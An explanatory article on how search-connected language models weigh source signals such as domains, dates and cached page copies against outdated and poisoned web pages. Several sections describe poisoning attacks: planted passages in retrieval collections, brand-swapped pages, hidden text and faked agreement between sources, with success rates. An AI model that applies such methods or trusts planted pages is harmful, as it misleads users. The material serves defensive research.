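# Dates, domains and other source signals as a defence for language models that read the web

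## What does a search-connected model learn about where a page comes from?

A web-grounded model is a language model that answers questions using pages that a search tool fetches while the model works. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all work this way. Search lets a model answer questions about events later than its training data, but it also makes the answer depend on whoever wrote the pages. Anyone can publish on the web, and a page that was accurate when written often stays online after the facts have changed.

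When two web pages conflict, people often look beyond the wording to where each page comes from. They may check its publisher, web address and age, and occasionally whether it carries a digital signature. These signs of origin or age are called provenance cues. A language model could use them too, but whether that would protect it depends on which cues it receives and how easily someone selling a product can fake them.

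### From the question to the answer

Web-grounded models use a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for a question and places them in the model's input before the model answers. Early RAG systems mostly drew on a fixed collection of documents. Web-grounded models get their documents from the open web and choose what to search for.

Suppose a tenant asks how many weeks' notice a landlord must give. According to Google's documentation, a Gemini model first judges whether a search would improve the answer. This step matters because a model that answers from memory has no page to examine. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, lists prices, news and facts about particular organisations as reasons to search and established facts as reasons to answer directly, but a notice period could fit either category.

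If the model searches, it writes one or more queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes each entry as a web address (URL), a title, a snippet (the short summary under a search result) and, where the tool could extract it, the text of the page. The engine may have weighed each site's reputation, but the model receives only the resulting order. Studies disagree on how much that order sways models. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) tested a single altered page in frozen search results. The page led the two most susceptible models to recommend a nonexistent product in 27% of trials when it was at the top of the list, but in only 1–4% when it was lower down. Chen, Ren and colleagues found that rank made no difference to the success of their attacks. The results may differ because their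 models could go on searching, while Luo and Chen's answered from ten fixed documents.

The search stage also limits what kind of publisher a model can cite. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected 112,000 responses from ten search-connected models. Differences between the five companies that provide the models accounted for 88–96% of the variance in citation quality. The researchers take this as a sign that the search system determines the sources more than the model does. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since models from one company share training methods as well as a search engine.

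Next the tool reduces each page to text. This removes layout, logos and advertising. It may also remove a byline or a correction notice, because some tools pass on only the passages that match the query. Brave, a search company that sells results to AI developers, by default fits extracts from up to 20 pages into about 8,192 tokens (word fragments), with at most 4,096 from any one page. Extraction can also pick up text that a browser never displays. When Chen and colleagues hid false evidence in such text on otherwise harmless pages, 13 models recommended the attackers' product in 2.4% of cases on average, though Gemini 3 Flash did so in 18.2%.

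Some tools filter the search results again before the model reads them. Since a February 2026 version, Anthropic's tool has let Claude write and run code that filters results before they enter the context window, the text a model can take in at once. The date attached to a result reaches the model only if the code keeps it. The citations in the model's answer then give the human reader fewer cues than the model had. Anthropic's citations include the URL, the title and up to 150 characters of the source, but not the date that came with the search result.

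### Which cues have a field of their own

All four companies documented here return a page's URL and title, but they differ on dates. Anthropic adds a field named `page_age`, defined as the time of the site's last update, and Brave adds `age`, which is empty when Brave has no date for the page. OpenAI's *Web search* documents no date field, and neither does Google's Gemini guide or *GroundingMetadata*, the corresponding reference for Google's cloud platform. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which describes a companion tool for retrieving whole pages, lists only the time of retrieval.

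| Tool | Identity of the page | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, search | URL, title | `page_age`: last update |
| Anthropic, fetch | URL, title | `retrieved_at`: moment of fetching |
| Brave, LLM Context | URL, title, hostname; site name and the page's own description on request | `age`: the page's date, where known; time of last fetch on request |
| OpenAI, web search | URL, title; complete list of URLs consulted on request | none documented |
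| Google, Gemini | URL, title | none documented |
| Google, cloud platform | URL, title, domain | none documented |

The OpenAI and Google rows describe what a developer receives, and the models may receive more. Any model can also find a date in the text of a page if the extraction kept it.

Similar-looking time fields measure different things. A page from 2015 that the tool fetches this morning gets this morning's `retrieved_at`, and its text may be older than the live version because Anthropic stores copies of fetched pages for reuse. Brave's news interface provides both a `page_age`, which comes from the source page, and a `page_fetched`, which is when Brave last visited the page. But the page's owner chooses the date on the source page, and such dates are often unreliable. Even a correct date can be irrelevant to the question. In Anthropic's sample response, Claude looks up the birth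 date of the mathematician Claude Shannon and receives a Wikipedia article with a `page_age` of April 2025, which has no bearing on his birth in 1916.

None of the formats in the table has a field for an author or a signature. The domain is the cue that developers can most easily act on. Anthropic and OpenAI let developers limit a search to listed domains or exclude listed ones, and OpenAI's lists can hold up to 100 domains. Brave accepts custom rules for re-ranking sources, and Google says its domain field can be used to filter out low-quality sources. All of these options require the developer to know already which domains deserve trust.

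### Sound, outdated and poisoned pages

The tenant's search may return a current, accurate page that gives the notice period now in force. It may also return an outdated page, which is honest and was once correct but no longer applies, such as a solicitor's article from before a change in the law. It may also return a poisoned page, which somebody wrote or altered to make a model that reads it give the answer they want. For example, a firm that sells help with tenancy disputes might publish a false deadline with its own phone number.

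The solicitor's article differs from the sound page in its validity period, the time during which a statement applies. This can differ from the date of publication. A page from twenty years ago is still sound if the rule it describes hasn't changed, while a page from last month is outdated if the rule changed last week. The solicitor's prose gives no hint of this, because the article was competently written, in the present tense, and correct at the time.

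A poisoned page can be equally hard to recognise by its wording. Luo and Chen took real pages from search results and replaced the main brand's name with an invented one, leaving the URL, length, style and surrounding text unchanged. With three such pages at the top of the results, 12 models recommended the invented brand in 42.7% of trials on average. The rate ranged from 13.3% for the most resistant model to 73.8% for the least resistant. When two of the models reasoned before answering, their rates rose by 18 and 9 percentage points.

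Prior knowledge seemed to help. The models fell for the invented brand in 22.8% of trials about phones and computers, where they have good prior knowledge of the real brands, and in 81.7% of trials about restaurants. This is a problem for using web search to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, because the model most needs the web on subjects where it cannot check a page against prior knowledge.

### Planted passages, in the laboratory and on sale

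Research on this kind of attack owes much to Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, who attacked RAG systems with fixed document collections. Such a system answers in two steps. A retriever turns the question Q and every text T in the collection into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar, and scores each text by

S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T)),

where f and g are the programs that produce the vectors and Sim measures their closeness. The system then hands the few highest-scoring texts to the language model, which answers from them. A planted passage must therefore meet two conditions: it must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the input. In the authors' illustration, a passage that makes Tim Cook the head of OpenAI since 2024 causes the system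 to name Cook when a user asks who runs the company.

Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean texts. The attackers could neither inspect the retriever nor query the model, but their attack success rate (the share of trials in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted) was 97% on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The basic system could not have used origin as a defence, because it selected texts by similarity alone and gave the model only the passages and the question, with nothing about who had written them. The attack was also easier than it would be on the open web, because the passages went straight into the collection, whereas a web page must first appear in the search results.

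Commercial operators can win such places. On March 15, 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme exposed a black market in generative engine optimization, the business of shaping web content so that AI systems feature it. According to Luo and Chen, who cite the South China Morning Post, the operators seeded fake reviews online and could bring a fake brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese AI assistants within hours. This method needs no access to the assistants, which were working as usual, recommending products based on what appeared to be customers' opinions.

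### How much a cue is worth

A cue helps to the extent that it appears more often on sound pages than on bad ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number, the frequency of the cue on sound pages divided by its frequency on bad pages. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a page is sound, once a reader has seen the cue:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × P(cue | sound) / P(cue | bad).

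In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pages, 900 are sound and 100 are poisoned, so the odds that a page is sound are 9:1. An institutional-looking domain appears on 60% of the sound pages (540) and 6% of the poisoned ones (6), a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds for pages with such a domain therefore rise to 540 to 6, or 90:1, while the odds for pages without one fall to 360 to 94, or slightly under 4:1. As a result, a model that relies on this cue will trust many honest small sites less.

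If attackers respond by forging the cue until it appears on 60% of poisoned pages as well, the count becomes 540 to 60, and the odds return to 9:1. The domain is then worthless as evidence. A model that still trusts the old ratio does worse than one that ignores domains, because it estimates that one page in 91 is poisoned when the true figure is one in ten. If the attackers put the cue on 90% of their pages, the odds drop to 6:1, and an institutional look becomes a reason for suspicion.

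The ratio also depends on which kind of bad page the reader has in mind. Institutions leave old pages online, so the same domain might appear on 60% of outdated pages. It would then have a ratio of 10 against poisoning and a ratio of 1 against obsolescence. A recent date might do the opposite. Hence the temptation to combine several cues by multiplying their ratios, which is legitimate only when the cues are independent of each other within each group of pages. In general, after a first cue A, a second cue B contributes

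P(B | A, sound) / P(B | A, bad).

Suppose B is the name of an institution at the head of the page, and it appears on exactly those pages that have the institutional-looking domain. Taken alone, B also has a ratio of 10. But once the reader knows the domain, the name follows with certainty on sound and poisoned pages alike, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and they stay at 90:1. Multiplying the two ratios of 10 would wrongly give odds of 900:1.

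Search tools can return the same fact about a page in several fields, and a model that treated each field as new evidence would count that fact more than once. In Google's sample response, one citation has a URL at uefa.com and the title "uefa.com". Brave returns a hostname that repeats part of the URL, and gives a page's date in four formats.

Agreement between pages raises the same problem, since three sites that support a claim are three pieces of evidence only if they reached it independently. Chen and colleagues tested two ways to fake agreement. In the first, three planted results of apparently different types backed the same product without mentioning one another. In the second, a planted review cited a planted authority, and a planted forum post cited both. Across the 13 models, the first attack succeeded 24.8% of the time on average and the second 37.2%, though neither ever succeeded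 against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Success rates rose with the number of distinct sources and stayed flat when the attackers repeated one source. The models apparently discounted plain copies, but many of them treated different-looking sites as independent sources.

### What it costs to fake a cue

A likelihood ratio describes the web at the time it was measured, and how long it stays accurate depends on how hard the cue is for an attacker to forge. An attacker can type any title, byline or date, and can register an institutional-looking domain for a fee. Putting a page on the real domain of a ministry or a university normally takes a break-in or an insider, and Chen and colleagues accordingly assume that their attackers do not control .gov sites, .edu sites or Wikipedia. That assumption is safer for government sites than for Wikipedia, which the public can edit. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative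 estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

Many other well-known domains are open in the same way. Luo and Chen sorted 2,250 search results, mostly for Chinese consumer questions, by who can publish on each page. User-generated pages (forums, question-and-answer sites, blog platforms) made up 23.2% of all results but 52.4% of first-place results, and 74% of the queries had at least one in the top three. Search engines rank these pages on the standing of the domain that hosts them, so anyone who opens an account can publish text that benefits from the domain's reputation.

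Models often cite pages that anyone can publish. Seo and colleagues took questions from 28 communities on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. In their sample, 29.2% of citations went to blogs and social media, 21.1% to company sites, 17.5% to official institutions and 8.8% to research. The true share of pages that anyone can publish is probably higher, because forums often blocked the crawler that the researchers used to collect the cited pages.

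A cue can be hard to forge and still be uninformative. The owner of a page cannot control when a search tool fetches it, but the fetch time is equally recent for sound, outdated and poisoned pages, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The date printed on a page may separate current pages from old ones fairly well among honest publishers, but an attacker can easily fake it.

Whether a source signal is worth forging also depends on what the forgery earns. Selling one pair of shoes wouldn't justify breaking into a ministry's website, but an operator with many clients has more to gain from registering a convincing domain, because it can carry pages for all of them.

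## What does the date on a web page tell a reader?

The solicitor's article in the tenant's search results could carry five different dates, all accurate. Suppose the firm published it in March 2019 and fixed a broken link in June 2024. In January 2026 the firm moved to a new website, and its publishing software gave every article that day's date. A search engine found the new address in February, and an AI company's tool fetched a copy last night. If the law changed in 2022, the article has been wrong since then, even though four of its five dates are later than the change.

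The table lists the dates that people tend to confuse. The tenant needs to know the one in the last row, the validity period.

| Date | Who sets it | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| First publication, as printed on the page | Publisher | Typing a new date |
| Last edit, as printed on the page | Publisher, often through software that renews it automatically | Saving the page again |
| Date in the markup (code behind the page that browsers do not display) | Publisher | Editing a line of code |
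| `Last-Modified`, which the web server sends along with the page | Publisher's server | Changing a server setting |
| Date in search results | Search engine, partly from the publisher's dates | Changing the dates the engine relies on |
| Date of a stored copy | Archive or search tool | Out of the publisher's hands |
| Validity period | Whoever controls the fact, such as a legislature | A new law, price or product |

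The publisher controls the first four rows and can change them easily. On many sites, correcting a comma renews the "last updated" line. Search engines have tried to discourage this. Google (2019) told news publishers that they could give an article a fresh date after a substantial change, but should not "artificially freshen" it without significant new information or some other compelling reason. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Date Bylines In Search Results Snippets Penalty* (2017), Gary Illyes of Google said that sites that fake recent dates can lose the date shown beside their search results. That penalty helps people who look at the results page, but a model that fetches the article still reads the fake date in its text.

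The date in Google's results is an estimate of when a page "was updated or published", according to Google's current guide, so a reader cannot tell which. Google bases the estimate on several factors because publishers sometimes leave out a date or give the wrong time zone. Its software can pick up the wrong date, such as one next to a link to a related story. Google therefore asks site owners to show a clearly labelled date, repeat it in the markup and remove stray dates. It also asks them not to use the date of an event the page describes. Google's guides don't give an error rate for the estimate.

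### Dates that software reads

*Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018) describes a crawler that looks for a date in a page's address, where many news sites put one, and in its markup. If it finds several dates, it takes the earliest. This prevents cosmetic updates from making a page look newer, but it also makes a page look too old when the publisher has rewritten it.

The evidence on `Last-Modified` is mixed. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) treats most values as valid, citing earlier research. According to the paper, servers rarely put the current time on every response or kept the old time after an edit. Much more often, they sent no date. But a rare fault can affect many pages if the site is large. *A Plan For Curating "Obsolete Data or Resources"* (2012) gives the example of Twitter, whose server reported the time of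 each request as the tweet's last modification, so a tweet from June 27, 2012 came back marked August 20.

Dates can also be too old by accident. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024) examined a large public archive of web pages and found the same date and time, 04:29:37 GMT on April 24, 2005, on pages from over 31,000 domains in a 2019 crawl. It also appeared on over 900 domains, mostly different ones, in a 2023 crawl. The author took this as a sign of a technical fault but had not found the cause.

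One might expect a search engine that compares several dates to date a page more accurately than any single field does. Researchers who test forecasting systems have relied on this.

### What date filters let through

To test whether a language model can forecast, researchers often ask it about events whose outcomes they already know, and let it read only pages from before a cutoff date. They commonly enforce the cutoff with a search engine's date filter. If the filter fails, the model can look up the answer instead of predicting it.

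*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. The researchers took 393 questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and set the cutoff to the day each question opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries per question, and the researchers fetched about 100 pages for each. The model gpt-oss-120b graded every page from 0 (no relevant information from after the cutoff) to 4 (reveals the answer). Grade 3 meant the page had major information that supported a strong inference or settled part of the question.

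| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages fetched | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page graded 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page graded 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The figures for questions are high partly because a question counts as leaked if just one page in a hundred contains a leak. A system that read only the top five results would probably encounter leaks less often. The model's grades seem reasonably reliable. They matched human grades on 76% of the 134 pages that people also graded (counting 0 and 1 as the same grade), and most mismatches were between neighbouring grades.

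Later information got past the filters in four ways:

- **Updates to the page.** One question, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filter returned a database of missile launches that had first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.
- **Related content.** For the same question, the filter returned an article from 2016 whose main text contained nothing later. A list of related articles on the page included a snippet about a launch in December 2023, which gave away the answer.
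- **Unreliable metadata.** For a question about whether another state would join NATO before 2024, the filter returned a page that gave 2020 as its last update. The text nevertheless mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A system that double-checked results against the page's own date would have let this one through.
- **Missing events.** Another question, from October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filter returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that none had happened.

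The CNN page should have been easy to exclude, because its address contains "2025/06". Even the simple crawler described earlier would have found that date.

Leakage was more common for older questions. Later information appeared on 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and on 27% of those for questions from 2025. This fits the idea that older pages have had more time to collect updates.

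To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, while one who answers 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with pages free of later information. It scored 0.108 (0.10 in the abstract) with only the pages graded 3 or 4, about five per question.

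This is closer to a worst case than to an average. The researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, and in the leaky condition they removed the dozens of harmless pages that would normally appear alongside it. The same model also graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it could misread a page the same way in both tasks.

### Old pages chosen with hindsight

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) had already warned that date filters were unreliable, because pages can change without a new publication date, comments and sidebars reflect the present, and search engines can't determine when a page first appeared. In one example, they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated January 14 but highlighted the prize,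 which the Nobel committee announced in October.

Paleka and colleagues also described a leak that accurate dates would not prevent. A search engine ranks old pages using information from after they were published. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to the period before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, a connection that made little sense until January 2021. They present these cases as strong hints, since outsiders cannot inspect the ranking. If they are right, a model can learn something about events after the cutoff date from which old pages a search returns, even when those pages are accurately dated and unedited.

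The proposed remedies all have drawbacks. A simpler ranking method, based on word counts, would contain no information about later events but would find worse pages. Restricting the search to Wikipedia and news sites with reliable dates leaves out most of the web. A filter that discards pages with later information still misses some. It can also make the forecaster look more accurate than it is, because a discarded page may have been misleading before it was updated, and the forecaster never sees that earlier version.

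### Checking the text as well as the date

Later systems add such filters anyway. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting agent with four defences. Brave's date filter runs first, and a language model then rejects results whose text contains information from after the cutoff. The agent's data tools also stop at the cutoff, and the system blocks web addresses that might reveal the outcome. A second language model reviewed the 1,377 search results that reached the agent and flagged 21 (1.5%) as leaks. It also judged that the filter had rejected 577 clean results, or 29.9% of all the clean ones. In a separate case with a March 2025 cutoff, the filter rejected a page about the weather in Dijon that mentioned June 2025 only as a typical June.

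Murphy's figures rely on one model to judge another's work, but Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, had people check theirs. Their system also combines a date restriction with a language model that reads each result. This model is given the result and the cutoff but not the question, and it rejects uncertain cases. The researchers drew 10,000 results at random from those that passed. Another model flagged 137 of them (1.37%) as stating something that happened after the cutoff, and human reviewers confirmed all 137. The reviewers also checked 1,000 unflagged results and found no leaks, which suggests a leak rate below about 0.3% among unflagged results. The total is therefore unlikely to be much above 1.7%.

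A low rate per result still adds up over a whole search. In the trials that Ma and colleagues used for a closer comparison of four models, about seven results per trial survived the filter. If leaks were independent of each other, the share of such trials with at least one leak would be

1 − (1 − 0.0137)⁷ ≈ 9%.

In Murphy's audit, similarly, the few flagged results affected 14 of the 76 questions for which the agent had searched the web.

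Ma and colleagues also measured how much the extra filter matters. On a scale from 0 to 100, the four models scored 41 to 45 without search and 56 to 61 with filtered pages. With the date restriction alone, they scored 13 to 16 points higher than with filtered pages. That difference is larger than the 11 points between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark. Not all of the extra score comes from leaks, because the filter keeps only 40–43% of the results and also removes schedules and predictions that a forecaster could fairly use.

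Clean pages clearly helped in OracleProto but made no difference in the audit by El Lahib and colleagues. The different cutoff dates may explain this. OracleProto allows pages up to the day before a question resolves, when useful news is more likely to exist, while the audit's cutoff was the day the question opened. However, a late cutoff can let in pages that reveal the answer. For a question on the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix with a recorded resolution date of June 8, OracleProto allowed pages from June 7, including a race report that named the top three drivers.

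### How old is the copy?

A model may also read an outdated version of the page, because AI search services store the pages they fetch and reuse them for later questions. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how old these copies are, in tests that began between September and November 2026. They let a service read a page on their own websites, changed the page and asked about it again. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's services gave outdated answers for a day or more.

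The researchers then tested public pages that display a steadily rising number, such as the length of a blockchain. They asked for the current value every 45 minutes for about three days and compared the answers with their own record. The median lag on most of these pages was close to zero for Google, about one hour for OpenAI, eight hours for xAI and eleven hours for Anthropic. Anthropic's tool reports when it fetched each copy, so the researchers also checked the age of its copies for 90 homepages that change often. Copies more than an hour old supplied 65% of its answers, and copies more than a week old supplied 7%.

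Publishers can do little about this. A website can use a header called `Cache-Control` to state how long others may reuse a copy of a page, but the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI largely ignored it. Where a public page set such a limit, 76% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy older than the limit allowed. From mid-October, Anthropic's service began fetching a fresh copy of the researchers' own pages if they carried the strictest setting, `no-store`. In about 60% of follow-up questions, OpenAI's service fetched the changed page but still answered from the old version. Chen, Canini and colleagues suspect that it answers from the stored copy and refreshes that copy for the next question.

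An eleven-hour lag hardly matters for a law on notice periods, but it matters for a price, a service outage or a correction that a newspaper has just posted. Users can't notice the lag, because none of these services shows them how old the copy is.

Chen, Canini and colleagues also found that some text on a page never reaches the model, and this could include the publisher's own date. Google's guide recommends putting publication and modification dates in a block of code called JSON-LD. When the researchers hid test codes in such a block, the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI never returned them. A date that appears only there would presumably be lost too, unless the search tool supplied it separately.

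### Evidence of age, but not of freshness

Records that the publisher doesn't control can show that a text is at least a certain age. If an archive's 2019 copy of the solicitor's article contains the same sentence about notice periods, the sentence is at least that old, whatever date the "last updated" line now shows. It may be older, since archives often capture pages some time after publication, as *It's All About The Cards* (2021) points out. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) uses a search engine's crawl date to estimate when a page appeared, because search engines usually find new pages quickly. Both methods require trust in whoever keeps the record. *Developing a system for securely time-stamping and visualizing the changes* (2018) argues for secure timestamps that do not depend on the archive.

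It is much harder to show that a text is new. Archives may have no earlier copy only because they never crawled the page, and when a firm moves its articles to new addresses, the old copies are harder to find.

Publishers' motives also make old dates more credible than recent ones. Sites gain readers by looking current and have little reason to look old, so a date from years ago is usually true, though it can still be wrong by accident, as on the NATO page. For the tenant, "last updated March 2019" is a good reason to check whether the law has changed since. "Last updated yesterday" could mean that the publisher revised the whole page, corrected a comma, rebuilt the website or lied about the date.

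In an invented example, 60% of current pages on notice periods and 50% of outdated ones carry a date from this year. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a recent date barely changes the odds that a page is current. But 5% of current pages and 40% of outdated ones carry a date from before the law changed, so such a date cuts those odds by a factor of eight.

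## Can models tell an outdated page from a current one?

A language model that notices a page is from 2019 could recall or look up what happened afterwards, and disregard the page if its rule no longer applies. An early large test, *HoH* (2025), put current and historical documents into one mock search engine and used 96,124 questions to measure how much the old ones harm RAG systems. A model can fail such a test because it never knew the right answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) separated these failures from those caused by old documents.

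### Official advice that changed

The researchers collected 317 cases in which official guidance reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One medical example is vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures, which was once a standard recommendation. Each case has a question, the current and former answers, and a document supporting each answer. Each document is a single line, derived from an official source, that gives a year and a recommendation. The model could always see the date, but not a web address, publisher or surrounding article.

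The measure has two steps. The researchers ask each question without a document and keep only those the model answers correctly. Then they add the outdated document and count how many of these answers the model loses:

flip rate = answers lost after reading the outdated document / answers correct without it.

Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly by itself. When the researchers added an old document and told the model to follow it, 39 of those 51 answers became wrong, a flip rate of 76%. The other 36 questions don't count. (The paper calls this rate "poisoning", although nobody has tampered with anything.)

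One of the paper's examples of a legal reversal shows how the conditions differ. In *Chevron* (1984), the US Supreme Court told judges to defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Suppose the question is whether judges must defer in this way.

| Condition | What the model gets besides the question | Right answer |
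|---|---|---|
| No document | Nothing | No |
| Outdated document | A line dated 1984 that says judges must defer | No |
| Outdated document with instruction | The same line, and an order to follow it over prior knowledge | No |
| Current document | A line dated 2024 that says judges decide for themselves | No |
| Date control, earlier date | The 1984 line and an evaluation date in 2020 | Yes |
| Date control, later date | The 1984 line and an evaluation date in 2025 | No |
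| Stated end of validity | The 1984 line, either evaluation date, and the fact that the rule applied until June 2024 | Yes in 2020, no in 2025 |

Llama 3.1, whose training data end in December 2023, would probably answer "yes" without any document, so its flip rate would exclude this question. A newer model whose training data cover *Loper Bright* would answer "no", and the test would show whether one line from 1984 can change its answer to "yes".

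### One old line against a correct answer

On the medical questions, the outdated line turned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers wrong and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's, with no instruction to follow it. Adding that instruction raised the rates to 66% and 75%, turning 19 more answers wrong in each model and none right.

The higher figures partly measure how well models follow instructions, because the models were instructed to put the document before their own knowledge. Operators of RAG systems do give such instructions, so the figures matter in practice, but 30% and 37% are better estimates of what models do by default. These two estimates come from two small models and about fifty questions each.

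The wording above the old line also mattered. When the researchers kept the old year but added that this was the "most current" documentation, Qwen's flip rate without the instruction rose from 37% to 61%. Llama's rose from 30% to 34%, which could be chance. Any publisher can call a page "most current", and for Qwen those words outweighed a date that contradicted them.

Larger models were not reliably better. The table gives flip rates with the instruction, which GPT-5.5 apparently received as well.

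| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 answered 92–100% of the questions correctly without help, but when told to follow the document, it lost 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine. It did much better in the other fields, though its software and policy figures are based on only 18 and 15 questions. Knowing the right answer is not enough to protect a model, at least under that instruction.

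Ahmed and colleagues also gave six Qwen and Llama models the current medical documents. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and the models corrected 97–100% of their wrong answers. The researchers conclude that models readily follow valid evidence but don't reliably resist outdated evidence.

That comparison is slightly biased against the models. A current document either agrees with the model's existing answer or corrects a mistake, while an outdated one contradicts an answer the model already had right. A model that ignored dates but sometimes stuck to its original answer would produce much the same pattern. Testing whether dates play any part requires keeping the document the same and changing only the date.

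### The same evidence on two dates

Ahmed and colleagues did this with 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying. They picked one evaluation date from before the change and one from after it. The old evidence, the question, the two possible answers and the instructions were identical down to the last character. They then compared how often the model chose the old answer on each date:

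gap = share of old answers while the rule applied − share of old answers after it lapsed.

A model that always switches at the right time has a gap of 1, and one that ignores the date has a gap of 0. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that also gave, in a sentence or a small table, the date on which the evidence stopped applying.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
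|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models made the right switch in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases with dates alone, and in 47 to 50 with a stated end of validity.

The six or seven switches probably reflect a real but small effect of dates, although changing any detail of a prompt can alter a model's answers. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the hidden text that precedes a conversation, on mathematics, coding and other tasks where the date is irrelevant. Between two dates from 2024–2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but these switches went both ways and mostly cancelled out. In the test with the 50 reversals, the gaps of 0.12 and 0.14 are exactly 6/50 and 7/50,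 so no answer switched in the wrong direction.

This result can make models look worse than they are, because the dates alone do not contain the answer. A model that sees a line from 1984 and an evaluation date in 2025 still needs to know that the rule was overturned between those dates, and Llama 3.1 could not have known this about *Chevron*. A person who had never heard of *Loper Bright* would fail in the same way. Once the prompt gives the date the rule ended, the model only has to work out whether 2025 is later than June 2024.

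The near-perfect scores are also hard to reproduce on the web, because a page rarely states when its content will lapse. Nobody writing about *Chevron* in 1984 could have known that the rule would end forty years later. Someone who knows about the change has to add the end date afterwards, and could usually add the new rule too. The main exceptions are things with a planned expiry, such as discounts and temporary regulations.

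Law is one of the better fields for testing this, because publishers of statutes often keep each version of a provision with the date it took effect. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) uses such records to write test questions in German. Its software pairs a version that took effect after a model's training with the previous one, and checks that the change is substantive, such as a different deadline or amount. It then writes a case in which the events happen after the change. The date of the events can decide which version applies. If the tenant's landlord gave notice before the law changed in 2022, the solicitor's outdated article may be the right one to read.

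### Noticing a problem and ignoring it

Models sometimes recognise that a document is old and follow it anyway. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues showed two small models medical recommendations, each with its date and an evaluation date, and asked whether each recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 86 of the 87 current documents "current". It gave the same label to only 10 of the 87 outdated ones and called nearly all the others "uncertain". Llama-3.1-8B labelled every outdated document "superseded", but it also gave that label to 39 of the current ones.

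Qwen's labels would make a useful warning, though they may reflect its medical knowledge more than the dates, since the two sets of documents make different recommendations. Qwen still got 36 of 49 questions wrong when told to follow an outdated document it had called uncertain, even though it could answer all 49 unaided. Llama got 35 of 53 wrong when it had called the document superseded. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, so the models did not see their own labels when they answered. Asking for the label first and then showing it to the model might work better.

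The researchers also looked inside the two large models. At each word or part of a word in a prompt, a model computes a long list of numbers called an internal state. The researchers took two prompts that differed only in the evaluation date and copied the state at that date from one prompt into the other. The model then answered almost as if the date had changed. In Llama-3.1-70B, this moved the preference between the two answers by 7.8 logits, which multiplies the odds by more than 2,000. Copying the state at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

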